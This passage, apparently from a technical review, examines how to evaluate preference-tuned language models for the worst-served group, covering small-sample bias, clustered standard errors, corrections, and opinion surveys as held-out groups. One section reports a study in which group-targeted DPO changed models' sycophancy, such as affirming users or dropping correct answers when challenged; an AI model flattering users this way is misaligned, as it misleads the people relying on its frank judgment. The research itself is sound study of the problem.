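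For preference pairs, the baseline can be an accuracy. Suppose the majority of the training groups and the majority of the held-out group prefer the same response on 70% of pairs, and that 80% of the held-out group sides with its own majority on every pair. A perfect model of the training groups then orders

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 62\%$$

of the held-out group's judgments correctly, while a perfect model of the held-out group would reach 80%. If a tuned model reaches 61%, more judgments from the same training groups would probably not help much. The baseline is not a strict upper limit, because a model may know something about the held-out group from its original training, or resemble one training group more than the average.

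A related check is whether a gain is specific to the group. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, DPO toward a group raised agreement with that group's answer from 29.1% to 40.6% on questions where groups' most common answers differed. Agreement with another group's answer fell slightly, to 28.0%. If the models had only learned which answers are popular in general, both figures would have risen.

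### Which group is worst

The worst group can change with the questions. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the answers of OpinionQA groups with the best weighted combination of several language models' answers. Among religious groups, the error was largest for Protestants in a 2017 survey wave and for agnostics in a 2021 wave. But among ideological groups, "very conservative" respondents were consistently the hardest to fit.

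The groups themselves may not have changed. The 2017 wave covered gender and health and the 2021 wave covered the economy and democracy, so either the topics or the years could explain the difference. The errors also come from combinations of existing models, not from a model tuned on preferences. But errors for the hardest groups were only 5–20% above their category's average, so a modest change in the questions can put another group last.

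An unstable worst group makes comparisons between methods hard to read. Suppose pooled DPO has accuracies of 60%, 62% and 70% on three held-out groups, and GR-DPO has 66%, 61% and 70%. Worst-group accuracy rises by one point, from 60% to 61%, but no group gained one point. One gained 6 points and another lost one. Researchers should therefore name the worst group and report the results for all the others. (The lowest of several noisy estimates also tends to be too low.)

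### Robust lotteries and the worst-group win rate

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, use the worst-group win rate to choose among finished models. They start from the maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for picking one of several models at random. On the pooled votes, no other model or lottery beats it more than half the time. A robust lottery $p$ instead makes the following quantity as large as possible:

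$$\min_g \min_q P_g(p \succ q)$$

Here $P_g(p \succ q)$ is the probability that a member of group $g$ prefers a response from $p$ to one from a rival lottery $q$. The result cannot exceed 50%, since a rival identical to $p$ ties with it. It is stricter than a win rate against one fixed model, such as the one Chakraborty and colleagues used for MaxMin-RLHF, because it compares $p$ with the strongest rival for each group.

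The main experiment used 37,109 votes from LMArena, a website where users compare the responses of two models. The votes were cast from April to July 2025 and covered 23 models. Users were grouped by whether they wrote in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. The ordinary maximal lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery divided its probability among four models, including DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the worst group's win rate on votes not used to choose the lottery. Khalaf and colleagues report a "modest decrease" for the best-served groups. All four language groups had supplied votes used to choose the lottery, so the experiment tested it on new votes from known groups.

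For each pair of models, they also calculated the probability that two groups, drawn in proportion to their votes, disagree about which model is better. For the five most contested pairs, this was 42–47%. For example, English-speaking users preferred Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the other three groups preferred Gemini.

These figures overstate the differences between the language groups. The measure cannot exceed 50% when groups split into two camps, and it counts a narrow preference the same as a strong one. Each non-English group cast only 5 to 30 votes on any of the five pairs. If every vote were a coin flip, all three smaller groups would lean against the English group on about one pair in eight, or some 32 of the 253 possible pairs. The five highest rates could therefore be largely due to chance. The higher win rate on separate votes is better evidence that the language groups differ.

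### What the metrics leave out

All these metrics measure how well a model fits a group's preferences, but tuning can also change other behavior. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* tested this by tuning four models toward the opinions of 13 US groups and then measuring seven forms of sycophancy, the tendency to please users rather than be accurate or frank. One metric was how strongly a model affirmed a poster whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong. Another was how often it abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The test prompts gave no information about the user's group.

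DPO toward Democrats' opinions made models affirm the author more on average, and DPO toward Republicans' opinions made them affirm the author less. The increase occurred in three of the four models and the decrease in all four. The models tuned toward Democrats also accepted the author's account of the conflict less, so one form of sycophancy increased while another decreased.

A single sycophancy score would hide much of this. Across all the tuned and prompted models, the individual metrics moved on average twice as far as their combined score. In 9 of the 52 models tuned with DPO, the combined score barely changed even though at least one metric moved by more than a standard deviation. The study trained each model only once and used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the pattern for any particular group is uncertain. The study also does not treat a change in how much a model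 affirms people as good or bad in itself.

The fit score in this study counts only a group's most common answer, so a model can score perfectly while leaving out a view that 45% of the group holds. People who lean toward neither party belong to no political group in the study, so no worst-group figure measures how well a model serves them.

### Arguments for and against judging by the worst group

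The egalitarian argument is that an average allows many small gains to outweigh a large loss for a few people. If a change in training raises accuracy by 1 point for 95% of users and lowers it by 15 points for the other 5%, average accuracy rises by 0.2 points. The 5% did nothing to deserve worse service, and they are too few to affect the average much. Judging by the worst group gives their interests weight however few they are. *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization* (2024) similarly argues that training for the worst-off group keeps a model from fitting some groups at the expense of others.

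One objection to worst-group loss is that it doesn't measure how well the model predicts the other groups. In the earlier example, the divided group's loss cannot fall below 0.688. If the model reaches that minimum, worst-group loss is 0.688 whether the united group's loss is 0.33 or 0.68. The largest excess loss would avoid this particular problem.

A group that a model fits poorly is also not necessarily disadvantaged. In the 2021 survey wave, Collina and colleagues found that the hardest income group to fit was people earning $100,000 or more. Favoring the worst-off because they have less would not justify putting this group first.

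The standard also depends heavily on how researchers draw the groups. A group of a dozen people can count as much as a group of 12 million, and splitting groups further can only lower the worst group's accuracy or leave it unchanged. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) chose groups partly because their preferences differed from the population's, and its confidence intervals do not account for that choice.

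The same study assumes that one more point on a rating scale is worth the same to everyone. Worst-group accuracy depends on a similar assumption, because it counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. A group with errors about the wording of recipes can score lower than a group with slightly less frequent errors about its religion, even if the second group minds its errors far more.

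## How small groups distort the results

Each group's measured accuracy depends partly on which annotators and response pairs happened to be in the test, so the lowest-scoring group is often lowest just by chance. When groups are small, chance alone can make one group score worst even if the model serves all of them equally well.

### Why the lowest result is too low

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.70 in each of ten groups, and researchers test it on 50 independent pairs per group. Each result has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/50}$, or about 0.065. The average of the ten results will be close to 0.70, but the expected value of the lowest is about 0.60. With 500 pairs per group, it is about 0.67. For $K$ groups with the same true accuracy $a$ and $n$ pairs each,

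$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lowest accuracy}] \approx a - c_K\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

where $c_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two groups, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The formula assumes independent pairs, independent errors between groups, and enough pairs for the normal approximation to hold. The best-to-worst gap has twice this bias, so ten equally well-served groups with 50 pairs each would show an expected gap of about 20 points.

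Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, analyzes the reverse problem, in which the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high. The bias is worst when the true values are equal. If one of the ten groups has a true accuracy of 0.60 and the other nine have 0.70, the lowest result averages about 0.57, which is 3 points too low, compared with 10 points too low when all ten have 0.70. A measured worst-group accuracy of 0.60 could therefore easily come from either case.

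One remedy is to use half of the pairs to find the worst group and the other half to measure its accuracy. This is unbiased if all groups have the same accuracy. Otherwise, the result tends to be too high because the first half may pick the wrong group. In the example with one group at 0.60, using 25 pairs per group identifies it only about 38% of the time, so the measured accuracy averages 0.66, 6 points too high. Van Hasselt proves that splitting the data can produce a larger bias than simply taking the most extreme estimate, and cites earlier proofs that no estimator is unbiased in all cases.

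### Many judgments from few people

Judgments by the same annotator are usually not independent, since some people's preferences are easier to predict than others'. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the model's successes on two judgments by the same person. If each annotator gives $m$ judgments, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent judgments that would carry as much information, is

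$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 20 annotators, 25 judgments each and a correlation of 0.1 between judgments by the same annotator, the effective sample size is $500/3.4$, or about 147. At an accuracy of 0.70, the 95% confidence interval is then about ±7.4 points, compared with ±4.0 if all 500 judgments are treated as independent. With ten such groups, the expected worst-group accuracy is 0.64, compared with 0.67 for independent judgments. At an accuracy of 0.70, even a correlation of 0.1 means that the model's accuracy for individual annotators has a standard deviation of about 14 points.

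The formula follows from the clustered standard error, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for tests with related questions, such as several questions about one passage. On one reading-comprehension test, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. In preference data, each annotator's judgments form a cluster.

The number of people matters more than the number of judgments. With the same correlation, 500 judgments give these effective sample sizes:

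| Annotators | Judgments each | Effective judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 46 |
| 20 | 25 | 147 |
| 50 | 10 | 263 |
| 100 | 5 | 357 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 |

If the 20 annotators gave 100 judgments each instead of 25, the total would rise to 2,000, but the effective number would rise only to 183. It can never exceed $20/0.1 = 200$. More judgments from these 20 people would measure their preferences more precisely but would not show how they differ from the rest of the group. For a group with 12 annotators in the data, the limit is 120.

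The calculation also assumes that the annotators are a random sample of their group. If all 20 Egyptians came from one recruitment website, the interval would not account for differences between its users and other Egyptians. If all 20 judged the same 25 pairs, the result would also depend on those pairs, which would lower the effective number further.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested how keeping track of raters changes the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart. They simulated a model that answered like the human raters and a worse copy with 20% of its answers altered at random. In one dataset, 123 people had each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. When the analysis ignored who gave each rating, 25,000 ratings were enough to tell the models apart by accuracy, but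 when it kept track of the raters, even 50,000 were not enough. For a set of social-media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, keeping track of the raters raised the required number from 1,000 to 5,000.

*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) reports a simulation with 100 documents and three judgments per summary. The chance of detecting a real difference dropped sharply when only a few annotators supplied the judgments. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

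### How many judgments a comparison needs

Suppose researchers want to distinguish an accuracy of 0.70 from one of 0.75. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. With separate, independent samples, each arm of the comparison needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.70\times0.30+0.75\times0.25)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

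judgments. If each annotator gives 25 judgments and the correlation is 0.1, this becomes 4,250 judgments from 170 people per arm. With only 20 annotators per arm, no number of judgments would be enough. At 25 judgments each, the smallest improvement over 0.70 that they could detect with 80% power is about 14 points.

Comparing two models on the same judgments takes far fewer judgments than comparing them on separate samples. Only pairs that the models order differently can favor one of them, because on every other pair both are right or both are wrong. Suppose the better model alone is right on 10% of the judgments and the other model alone on 5%, again a difference of 5 points. The variance of the difference per judgment is then $0.15 - 0.05^2 = 0.1475$, compared with 0.3975 for separate samples. About 460 independent judgments, shared by both models, are enough.

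Paired comparisons help in leave-one-group-out tests because researchers can test GR-DPO and pooled DPO on exactly the same held-out pairs. Judgments by the same annotator can still be correlated, so the standard error of the difference also needs to be clustered by annotator. Pairing helps less when testing whether a method serves Egyptians better than Japanese people, because the two groups have different annotators. At best, researchers can match the items if both groups judged the same ones.

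Averaging results over several random seeds, which control choices such as the order of the training data, reduces the variation between training runs but not the variation between samples of annotators. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds and 3.8 points between samples of 20 annotators. The total standard error is 3.9 points with one seed and 3.8 with five, but error bars based on the five seeds alone would be about 0.4 points. Ramesh and colleagues averaged their five-country results over five seeds, which makes the results less dependent on one lucky run but adds no survey questions or respondents.

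### Small groups in training

Small groups also add noise to training. GR-DPO corrects for group size with the factor $N/N_g$, which magnifies any unusual judgment among a small group's few pairs. In the earlier example with 900 pairs from group A and 100 from group B, a random batch of 20 pairs contains two from B on average, and about 12% of batches contain none.

An alternative is stratified sampling, which draws from each group in proportion to its weight, here ten pairs from A and ten from B. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) compares the two approaches mathematically. Both aim for the same average update, but the variance bound for reweighting grows with $N/n_{\min}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group, while the bound for stratified sampling does not. In the example, reweighting has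 nearly three times the variance of stratified sampling if pairs from both groups are equally noisy.

The stratified method also had higher worst-group accuracy than reweighting on three datasets of images and bank records. These experiments included privacy protections that affected the two methods differently, so sampling may not explain the whole gain. Stratified sampling cannot add missing data. The model would see each of B's pairs nine times as often as each of A's, so it would be more likely to memorize them.

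The smallest group also determines how much Jian and Yang can guarantee for TPO. They compare the parameters $\hat\theta$ learned from a sample with the parameters $\theta^*$ that unlimited data from the same groups would give. With high probability, and leaving out logarithmic factors,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\| \le C\, n_{\min}^{-1/4}$$

where $C$ depends on quantities such as the number of parameters. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many pairs from the smallest group, for instance 1,600 instead of 100. Collecting more from the larger groups does not improve this rate.

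The proof assumes that the policy is log-linear, which corresponds to tuning only a model's last layer, and that the comparisons are varied enough to provide information about every parameter. It gives an upper limit on the error, so the actual error may shrink faster than the bound. The bound does not cover groups absent from training.

### Corrections and what they cost

One option is to report the spread between groups and correct it for noise. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the variance of the measured accuracies is, on average, the true variance between groups plus the average squared standard error. Subtracting the second part gives

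$$\hat V = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_g (A_g - \bar A)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_g \hat\sigma_g^2$$

where $\bar A$ is the average of the group accuracies $A_g$, and $\hat\sigma_g$ is the standard error for group $g$. (They set negative results to zero.) For the ten equal groups with 50 pairs, the expected uncorrected variance is 0.0042, all of it noise.

Confidence intervals need a second correction because researchers often compute them with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and so adds another round of noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with 5,000 observations in total. When all groups had the same true accuracy, the 95% intervals from the once-corrected formula never contained the true variance of zero. When the groups differed, the intervals contained the true variance 60% to 68% of the time. With both rounds of noise corrected, they contained it 93% to 99.7% of the time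 in all the settings.

Correcting the measured spread between groups can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, and measured the share of high earners it identified in each racial and age group. The uncorrected intervals for the spread indicated real differences between groups, while the double-corrected ones included zero. However, this method doesn't correct the minimum, so it cannot identify the worst group or estimate its accuracy. With annotators as clusters, the standard errors and the resampling would also have to treat each person as one unit.

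Another option is to let groups borrow information from each other. *SureMap* (2024), a method for estimating a model's performance in many groups at once, uses two simple baselines. One takes each group's own average, which is unbiased but noisy. The other assigns the overall average to every group, which is much less noisy but usually biased. Hierarchical models use a compromise called partial pooling:

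$$\tilde A_g = w_g A_g + (1-w_g)\bar A, \qquad w_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_g^2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the true standard deviation between groups. If it is 5 points and the overall accuracy is 70%, a group measured at 60% on 50 independent pairs has an estimated accuracy of about 66%. With 500 pairs, the estimate is about 61%. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) also uses the groups' shared characteristics, such as age or gender, and reports reliable estimates even for some groups with fewer than 25 observations.

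Partial pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide the problem that a held-out test is meant to find. If accuracy on a small group really is 60% because the group's preferences are unusual, pooling moves its estimate toward those of groups it does not resemble, so researchers should also report the unpooled results.

Merging small groups can also hide a model's low accuracy for some of them. Researchers often drop small groups or combine them into a category such as "other", according to the structured-regression paper. If 80% of the judgments in a merged group come from people for whom the model's accuracy is 75%, and 20% from people for whom it is 50%, the combined figure is 70%. Merging makes the most sense when the groups have similar preferences, and researchers should decide whether to merge before they see the test results.

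Simultaneous intervals keep the groups separate and account for how many there are. With ten groups, if each group's 99.5% interval is accurate, all ten contain the true values at least 95% of the time. When they do, the worst group's true accuracy lies between the smallest lower limit and the smallest upper limit. If the lowest result is 60% on 50 independent pairs per group, this range is roughly 41% to 79%. With 500 pairs per group and a lowest result of 67%, it is about 61% to 73%. These intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals, and getting back to the ordinary width takes about twice as much data.

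*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers Holm's procedure for testing whether one method beats another in each group. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods are equally good. With ten comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/10 to count as significant, the next smallest below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. The procedure must include every comparison the researchers made, not just those they want to report.

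### Collecting more data where it matters

More data from small groups would reduce most of these problems, but human judgments are expensive. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a limited budget among people. In its setup, a small language model predicts the preferences of many personas, and these predictions serve as training labels. A method called WAPA then selects which of them to replace with human labels.

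WAPA first estimates how wrong each prediction is likely to be. If the small model gives one response a probability of $\hat p$ and three other models give it $\hat\mu$ on average, the expected squared error is

$$s = \hat\mu(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat\mu)\hat p^2$$

The value of a human label for persona $i$ is roughly proportional to $s\,w_i\,(U_i+0.5)^{r-1}$. The weight $w_i$ can favor a chosen priority group, and $U_i$ is the current quality of the persona's labels, with 1 as a perfect score. The setting $r$ controls how much extra value is given to labels for personas whose preferences are poorly represented, with none at $r=1$. At $r=-5$, a label for a persona with a quality of 0.75 is worth about 1.6 times as much as an equally informative label for one at 0.85. The algorithm picks the most valuable label, updates $U_i$ and repeats until the budget runs out.

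The researchers tested this on persona collections for different regions, with a randomly chosen 10% of personas as the priority group. Replacing 20% of the labels in the Africa collection gave these label qualities, in percent:

| Selection of labels | All personas | Lowest 10% | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WAPA, equal weights, $r=1$ | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
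| WAPA, double weight for priority group, $r=-5$ | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Favoring the priority group did little harm to the other personas here. With double weight and $r=1$, however, that group received more than a third of the budget, and both the average and the lowest 10% did worse than with $r=-5$.

Ding and colleagues then used DPO to train models on the labels from four collections. With double weight and $r=-5$, WAPA achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from replacing every predicted label with the true one, compared with 50% to 59% for the best competing method. WAPA's range includes results for personas absent from training, but those personas were new individuals, not a held-out group.

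The choice of whom to favor had little effect after training. Across four combinations of settings on two collections, each result for personas seen in training varied by at most 0.13 points. WAPA's gains over random selection were at least 0.37 points, so most of the benefit probably came from finding wrong labels, regardless of whose they were. The "human" labels were simulated by revealing stored answers, and the preferences in these collections were synthetic.

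WAPA, a method for collecting training data, would be unsuitable for choosing test pairs because it targets judgments that a model predicts badly, so the measured accuracy would probably be too low. For a test, researchers should recruit more members of the small groups at random. If each annotator gives 25 judgments with a correlation of 0.1, adding 20 people to a group of 20 lowers its standard error from 3.8 to 2.7 points, while adding them to a group of 200 lowers it only from 1.20 to 1.14. If researchers add people only to the group with the lowest accuracy, they should estimate its accuracy from the new people alone, because the group may have come last by chance.

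## Opinion surveys as a source of held-out groups

Few preference datasets have enough annotators in each group for the comparisons above. Large opinion surveys are better suited to these comparisons because they recruit thousands of people to represent a population and ask them all the same questions with the same answer options. Researchers can hold out a country or a demographic group from such a survey, but they must first convert the multiple-choice answers into training data for a language model.

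### Who answered, and what one record holds

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. Pew recruits its panel from randomly chosen US addresses, and between 2,500 and 10,200 people answered each poll. The data include each person's answers, 12 traits such as religion, income and party, and a weight that corrects for imbalances in the sample. The share of any group that gave an answer is the total weight of the members who gave it, divided by the total weight of the group.

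*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduces SubPOP, a larger dataset built from other polls of the same panel and from the General Social Survey, run by a research institute at the University of Chicago.

For comparisons between countries, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) combined Pew's international surveys with the World Values Survey, a research project on people's values and beliefs, to make GlobalOpinionQA. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mainly used World Values Survey data from the 2017–2022 round.

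| Dataset | Questions | Groups | One record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 1,498 | 60 US groups | One person's answers, traits and weight |
| SubPOP | 3,362 | 22 US groups | A question, a group and its answer shares |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 2,556 | 138 countries | A question and each country's answer shares |
| World Values Survey (Cao and colleagues) | about 245 | 65 countries | A question, a country and its answer shares |

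In one record from the last dataset, for example, 15% of people in Andorra are very interested in politics, 29% somewhat, 28% not very and 28% not at all.

Many experiments on OpinionQA use only 22 of its groups and 500 of its questions. Santurkar and colleagues selected those questions because the groups often disagreed on them, so the groups look more different in these experiments than they would across the whole survey.

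A large survey can also contain very small groups. About 2,600 people answered one of the 2021 polls, and 0.7% of them were Muslim, according to Suh and colleagues. That is roughly 18 people, so one person changing an answer would move the group's figure by more than 5 percentage points.

### From answer shares to preference pairs

DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but a survey reports the share of respondents who chose each answer. Suppose 45% of a country's respondents chose answer A, 40% chose B and 15% chose C. The simplest conversion makes the most popular answer the preferred response and a random other answer the rejected one, as in the five-country GR-IPO experiment. A then wins every pair, so the pairs don't reflect the preference of the 40% who chose B.

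The alternative is to draw the preferred answer in proportion to the shares, and the rejected one at random from the rest. These are the expected numbers per 100 pairs:

| Pair | Most popular answer always wins | Winner drawn from the shares |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50 | 22.5 |
| A over C | 50 | 22.5 |
| B over A | 0 | 20 |
| B over C | 0 | 20 |
| C over A | 0 | 7.5 |
| C over B | 0 | 7.5 |

With the second method, A beats B in 53% of their pairings, which matches the ratio of 45 to 40. But no model can order all the pairs correctly. The best ranking (A, then B, then C) gets 65% of them right, while the best ranking for a country split 90/5/5 gets 92.5%. The divided country would therefore have the worst-group accuracy even with the best ranking for each.

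Both methods also require guessing people's second choices, which the survey didn't record. If A is "agree", B is "disagree" and C is "strongly disagree", the people who chose C would presumably prefer B to A. B would then beat A by 55% to 45% in a direct comparison, although A is the most popular answer.

Drawing pairs from the shares is still not enough to make DPO reproduce them. The pairs in the last column fit a Bradley–Terry model in which each answer's reward is the logarithm of its share $p(y)$. Under the KL penalty, the best policy is then

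$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p(y)^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability, tuning with $\beta = 1$ reproduces the 45/40/15 split. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the tuned model gives answer A 76% of the time, B 24% and C almost never.

### GDPO

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, found such a drift toward the majority in practice. They attribute it to conflicting pairs, whose effects on the DPO loss can cancel out. Their remedy is group distributional preference optimization (GDPO), in which the model first states an opinion, which they call a belief, and then writes a response that expresses it. For a question $x$ and a belief $b$, the loss is

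$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(b \mid x),\, p^*(b \mid x)\big) - \log p_\theta(b \mid x) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w \mid b) - s(y_l \mid b)\,]\big)$$

The first term moves the model's belief probabilities toward the group's actual shares $p^*$, and the second trains the model to write out the belief. The third is the DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt, so $s(y \mid b)$ compares the tuned and reference probabilities of a response given that belief. A response that criticizes the European Union's climate policy can then be preferred when the belief is "very bad job" and rejected when it is "somewhat good job", without the two pairs conflicting. *A-IPO* (2025) notes that GDPO reduces to ordinary DPO if there is only one belief.

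The survey experiment used GlobalOpinionQA questions from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. GPT-3.5 rephrased the questions and wrote a response for each opinion. Yao and colleagues then measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's shares and the country's, where 0 means that they are identical. For Pythia-2.8B, the larger of the two models they trained, the results were:

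| Country | Supervised tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO moved the model away from the shares it had already learned in supervised tuning, while GDPO moved it closer to them. GDPO's improvement came from the part of its loss that trains the beliefs, which narrowed the gap considerably on its own, while the preference part alone did not.

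GDPO trains a separate model for each country and uses that country's shares as the target. A held-out country's shares are missing, so someone has to predict them from other groups.

### Group Preference Optimization

In an early experiment on this problem, Zhao and colleagues tested GPO by holding out some of 22 US groups and 14 countries. A language model first turns each question, with one of its answer options, into an embedding. GPO's small network receives these embeddings for some questions along with the group's answer shares, and predicts the shares for other questions. In training, the algorithm repeatedly picks a group, splits its questions at random into known and unknown ones, and improves the network's predictions for the unknown ones. At test time, the network stays fixed and receives 15 or 20 answers from a held-out group, depending on the language model.

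Averaged over two language models and three ways of splitting the groups, GPO's predictions scored 7.1% higher than the next-best method's for US groups and 8.4% higher for countries. For US groups, the next-best method was a language model tuned to do the same task from examples in its prompt. Scores did not rise steadily with more training countries. They were 0.80, 0.82 and 0.80 with 40%, 60% and 80% of the countries in training, but each split had different test countries, and the last had only about three.

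The experiment therefore tests few-shot adaptation rather than robust training. Each of the 15 "answers" gives the share of a country's respondents who chose each option on one question, so a developer would have to poll a new country before using GPO there.

### New countries and new questions

Cao and colleagues tuned seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to predict the share of people in a country who chose each answer, using data from 46 countries and 150 questions. They then tested the models on eight African countries, on 11 countries with a medium GDP, and on questions about politics and culture that were not in the training data. Nigeria and Morocco are in both sets of test countries. For each test country, the models were given its name but none of its survey answers. Holding out all the African countries in the survey together kept close neighbors, such as Tunisia and Morocco,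 out of training.

As a control, they replaced the country in each test prompt with a randomly chosen one. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B-Instruct as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a perfect prediction scores 1:

| Test | Untuned | Tuned, random country named | Tuned, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African countries, training questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
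| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Medium-GDP countries, training questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

New questions hurt the model's performance more than new countries did, lowering its score by about 0.1 for both sets of held-out countries. On new questions, the held-out countries scored no lower than the training countries, so leaving them out of training did little or no harm. The other Llama model and the two Vicuna models show much the same pattern. The pattern is far less clear for the three Qwen models, the smallest of which scored higher on new questions than on training questions in the African countries.

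The middle column shows that a high score on a held-out country can mostly reflect similarities in how countries answer. On training questions for African countries, tuning raised the score by 0.231, and 0.176 of that gain remained when the prompt named a random country. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from learning how people answer such questions in general. The share was 90% for medium-GDP countries on new questions.

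Cao and colleagues also found that the models' predictions for the same question varied less between countries than people's answers did, with or without tuning. This kind of error would matter most for a country with unusual views, which is the case a held-out test is meant to detect.

### New groups within one country

Suh and colleagues ran a similar test within the United States. They tuned Llama-2-7B on SubPOP's 22 groups, then tested it on OpinionQA questions for the same groups and for 23 others, including every age group. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual shares. The gap to close was the untuned model's distance minus a floor that comes from survey sampling noise. For people aged 18 to 29, tuning reduced the distance from 0.185 to 0.096 and the floor was 0.023, so tuning closed $0.089/0.162 = 55\%$ of the gap.

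On average, tuning closed 46.7% of the gap for the groups in the training data and 43.1% for the new ones. The model did worst on people whose race was recorded as "Other" (27.5%) and on Orthodox Christians (29.8%). Suh and colleagues suspect that "Other" covers too many backgrounds for the model to infer that group's opinions from those of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic respondents. Group size probably matters too, since tuning closed only about 38% of the gap for Muslims and for Hindus, even though both were in the training data.

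The small average difference is encouraging, but the groups overlap, so the training data for women or Democrats included young adults' opinions. The test questions were new, so the training data did not include the answers to them. "Very conservative" respondents, for whom tuning closed 55.5% of the gap, also closely resemble the "conservative" group used in training.

Neither study includes a model trained with the held-out groups added. The 3.6-point difference in SubPOP is between different groups of people, so it does not measure the effect of leaving a group out of training.

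SubPOP also provides direct evidence of what is lost by training only on the most popular answer. The untuned model's average distance on OpinionQA was 0.173. Suh and colleagues reduced it to 0.106 by training on the full shares of answers in each group, but only to 0.163 by training on each group's most popular answer. Most of the improvement was therefore lost when the minority answers were left out. They used supervised tuning for this comparison, and the size of the effect could differ for DPO.

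### Proxies built for another place

Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, predicted survey results without tuning a model. They had a language model answer the survey as up to 300 characters, called proxies, and used regression to weight the proxies so that their combined answers matched the real population's. They fitted the weights on 85% of the questions and tested them on the rest.

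For the World Values Survey, Wang and colleagues built one set of proxies for the United States and another for Hong Kong. When they refitted the American set's weights to Hong Kong's answers, it predicted Hong Kong better than the set built for Hong Kong. They attribute this to the American proxies' more diverse answers, which gave the regression a wider range of responses to combine.

It would be easy to take this as proof that Americans' preferences carry over to Hong Kong, but the method had most of Hong Kong's answers when it set the weights. Hong Kong was a held-out group only when the researchers wrote the proxies. And on questions where the two populations differed most, the proxies built for Hong Kong won more often. An average over all questions hides this, because on most questions the two places answer fairly similarly. (The correlation between their answer shares was 0.85.)

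### Survey answers and chatbot responses

The main advantage of surveys is that the groups answer the same questions, so unfamiliar prompts cannot explain a lower score on a held-out group. The lower score mostly reflects a difference in opinion, though translation and habits such as avoiding the extreme options can also affect it. Shared questions also let researchers calculate the transfer baseline. GlobalOpinionQA lacks some countries' answers to some questions, so researchers have to limit the test to questions that every group answered.

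None of the experiments in this section used GR-DPO or max-min optimization. Data exist for a leave-one-group-out test of those methods, and the five-country experiment would only need to leave one country out of each round of training.

Even a good result from such a test would be limited evidence about which chatbot responses people prefer, because choosing an opinion is different from judging a response. Someone who thinks the European Union is doing a very bad job on climate change may still want a chatbot to explain both sides. Survey answers also don't show what length or tone people prefer, or when they think a model should decline to answer. Yao and colleagues turned the options into full responses, which makes the data look like chatbot data, but no respondent compared those texts. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether agreement on multiple-choice questions carries over to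 open-ended conversation, and Durmus and colleagues caution that the surveys were not designed to evaluate language models. Survey answers probably predict response preferences best when a request asks for an opinion outright, and poorly when it asks for help with code or recipes.

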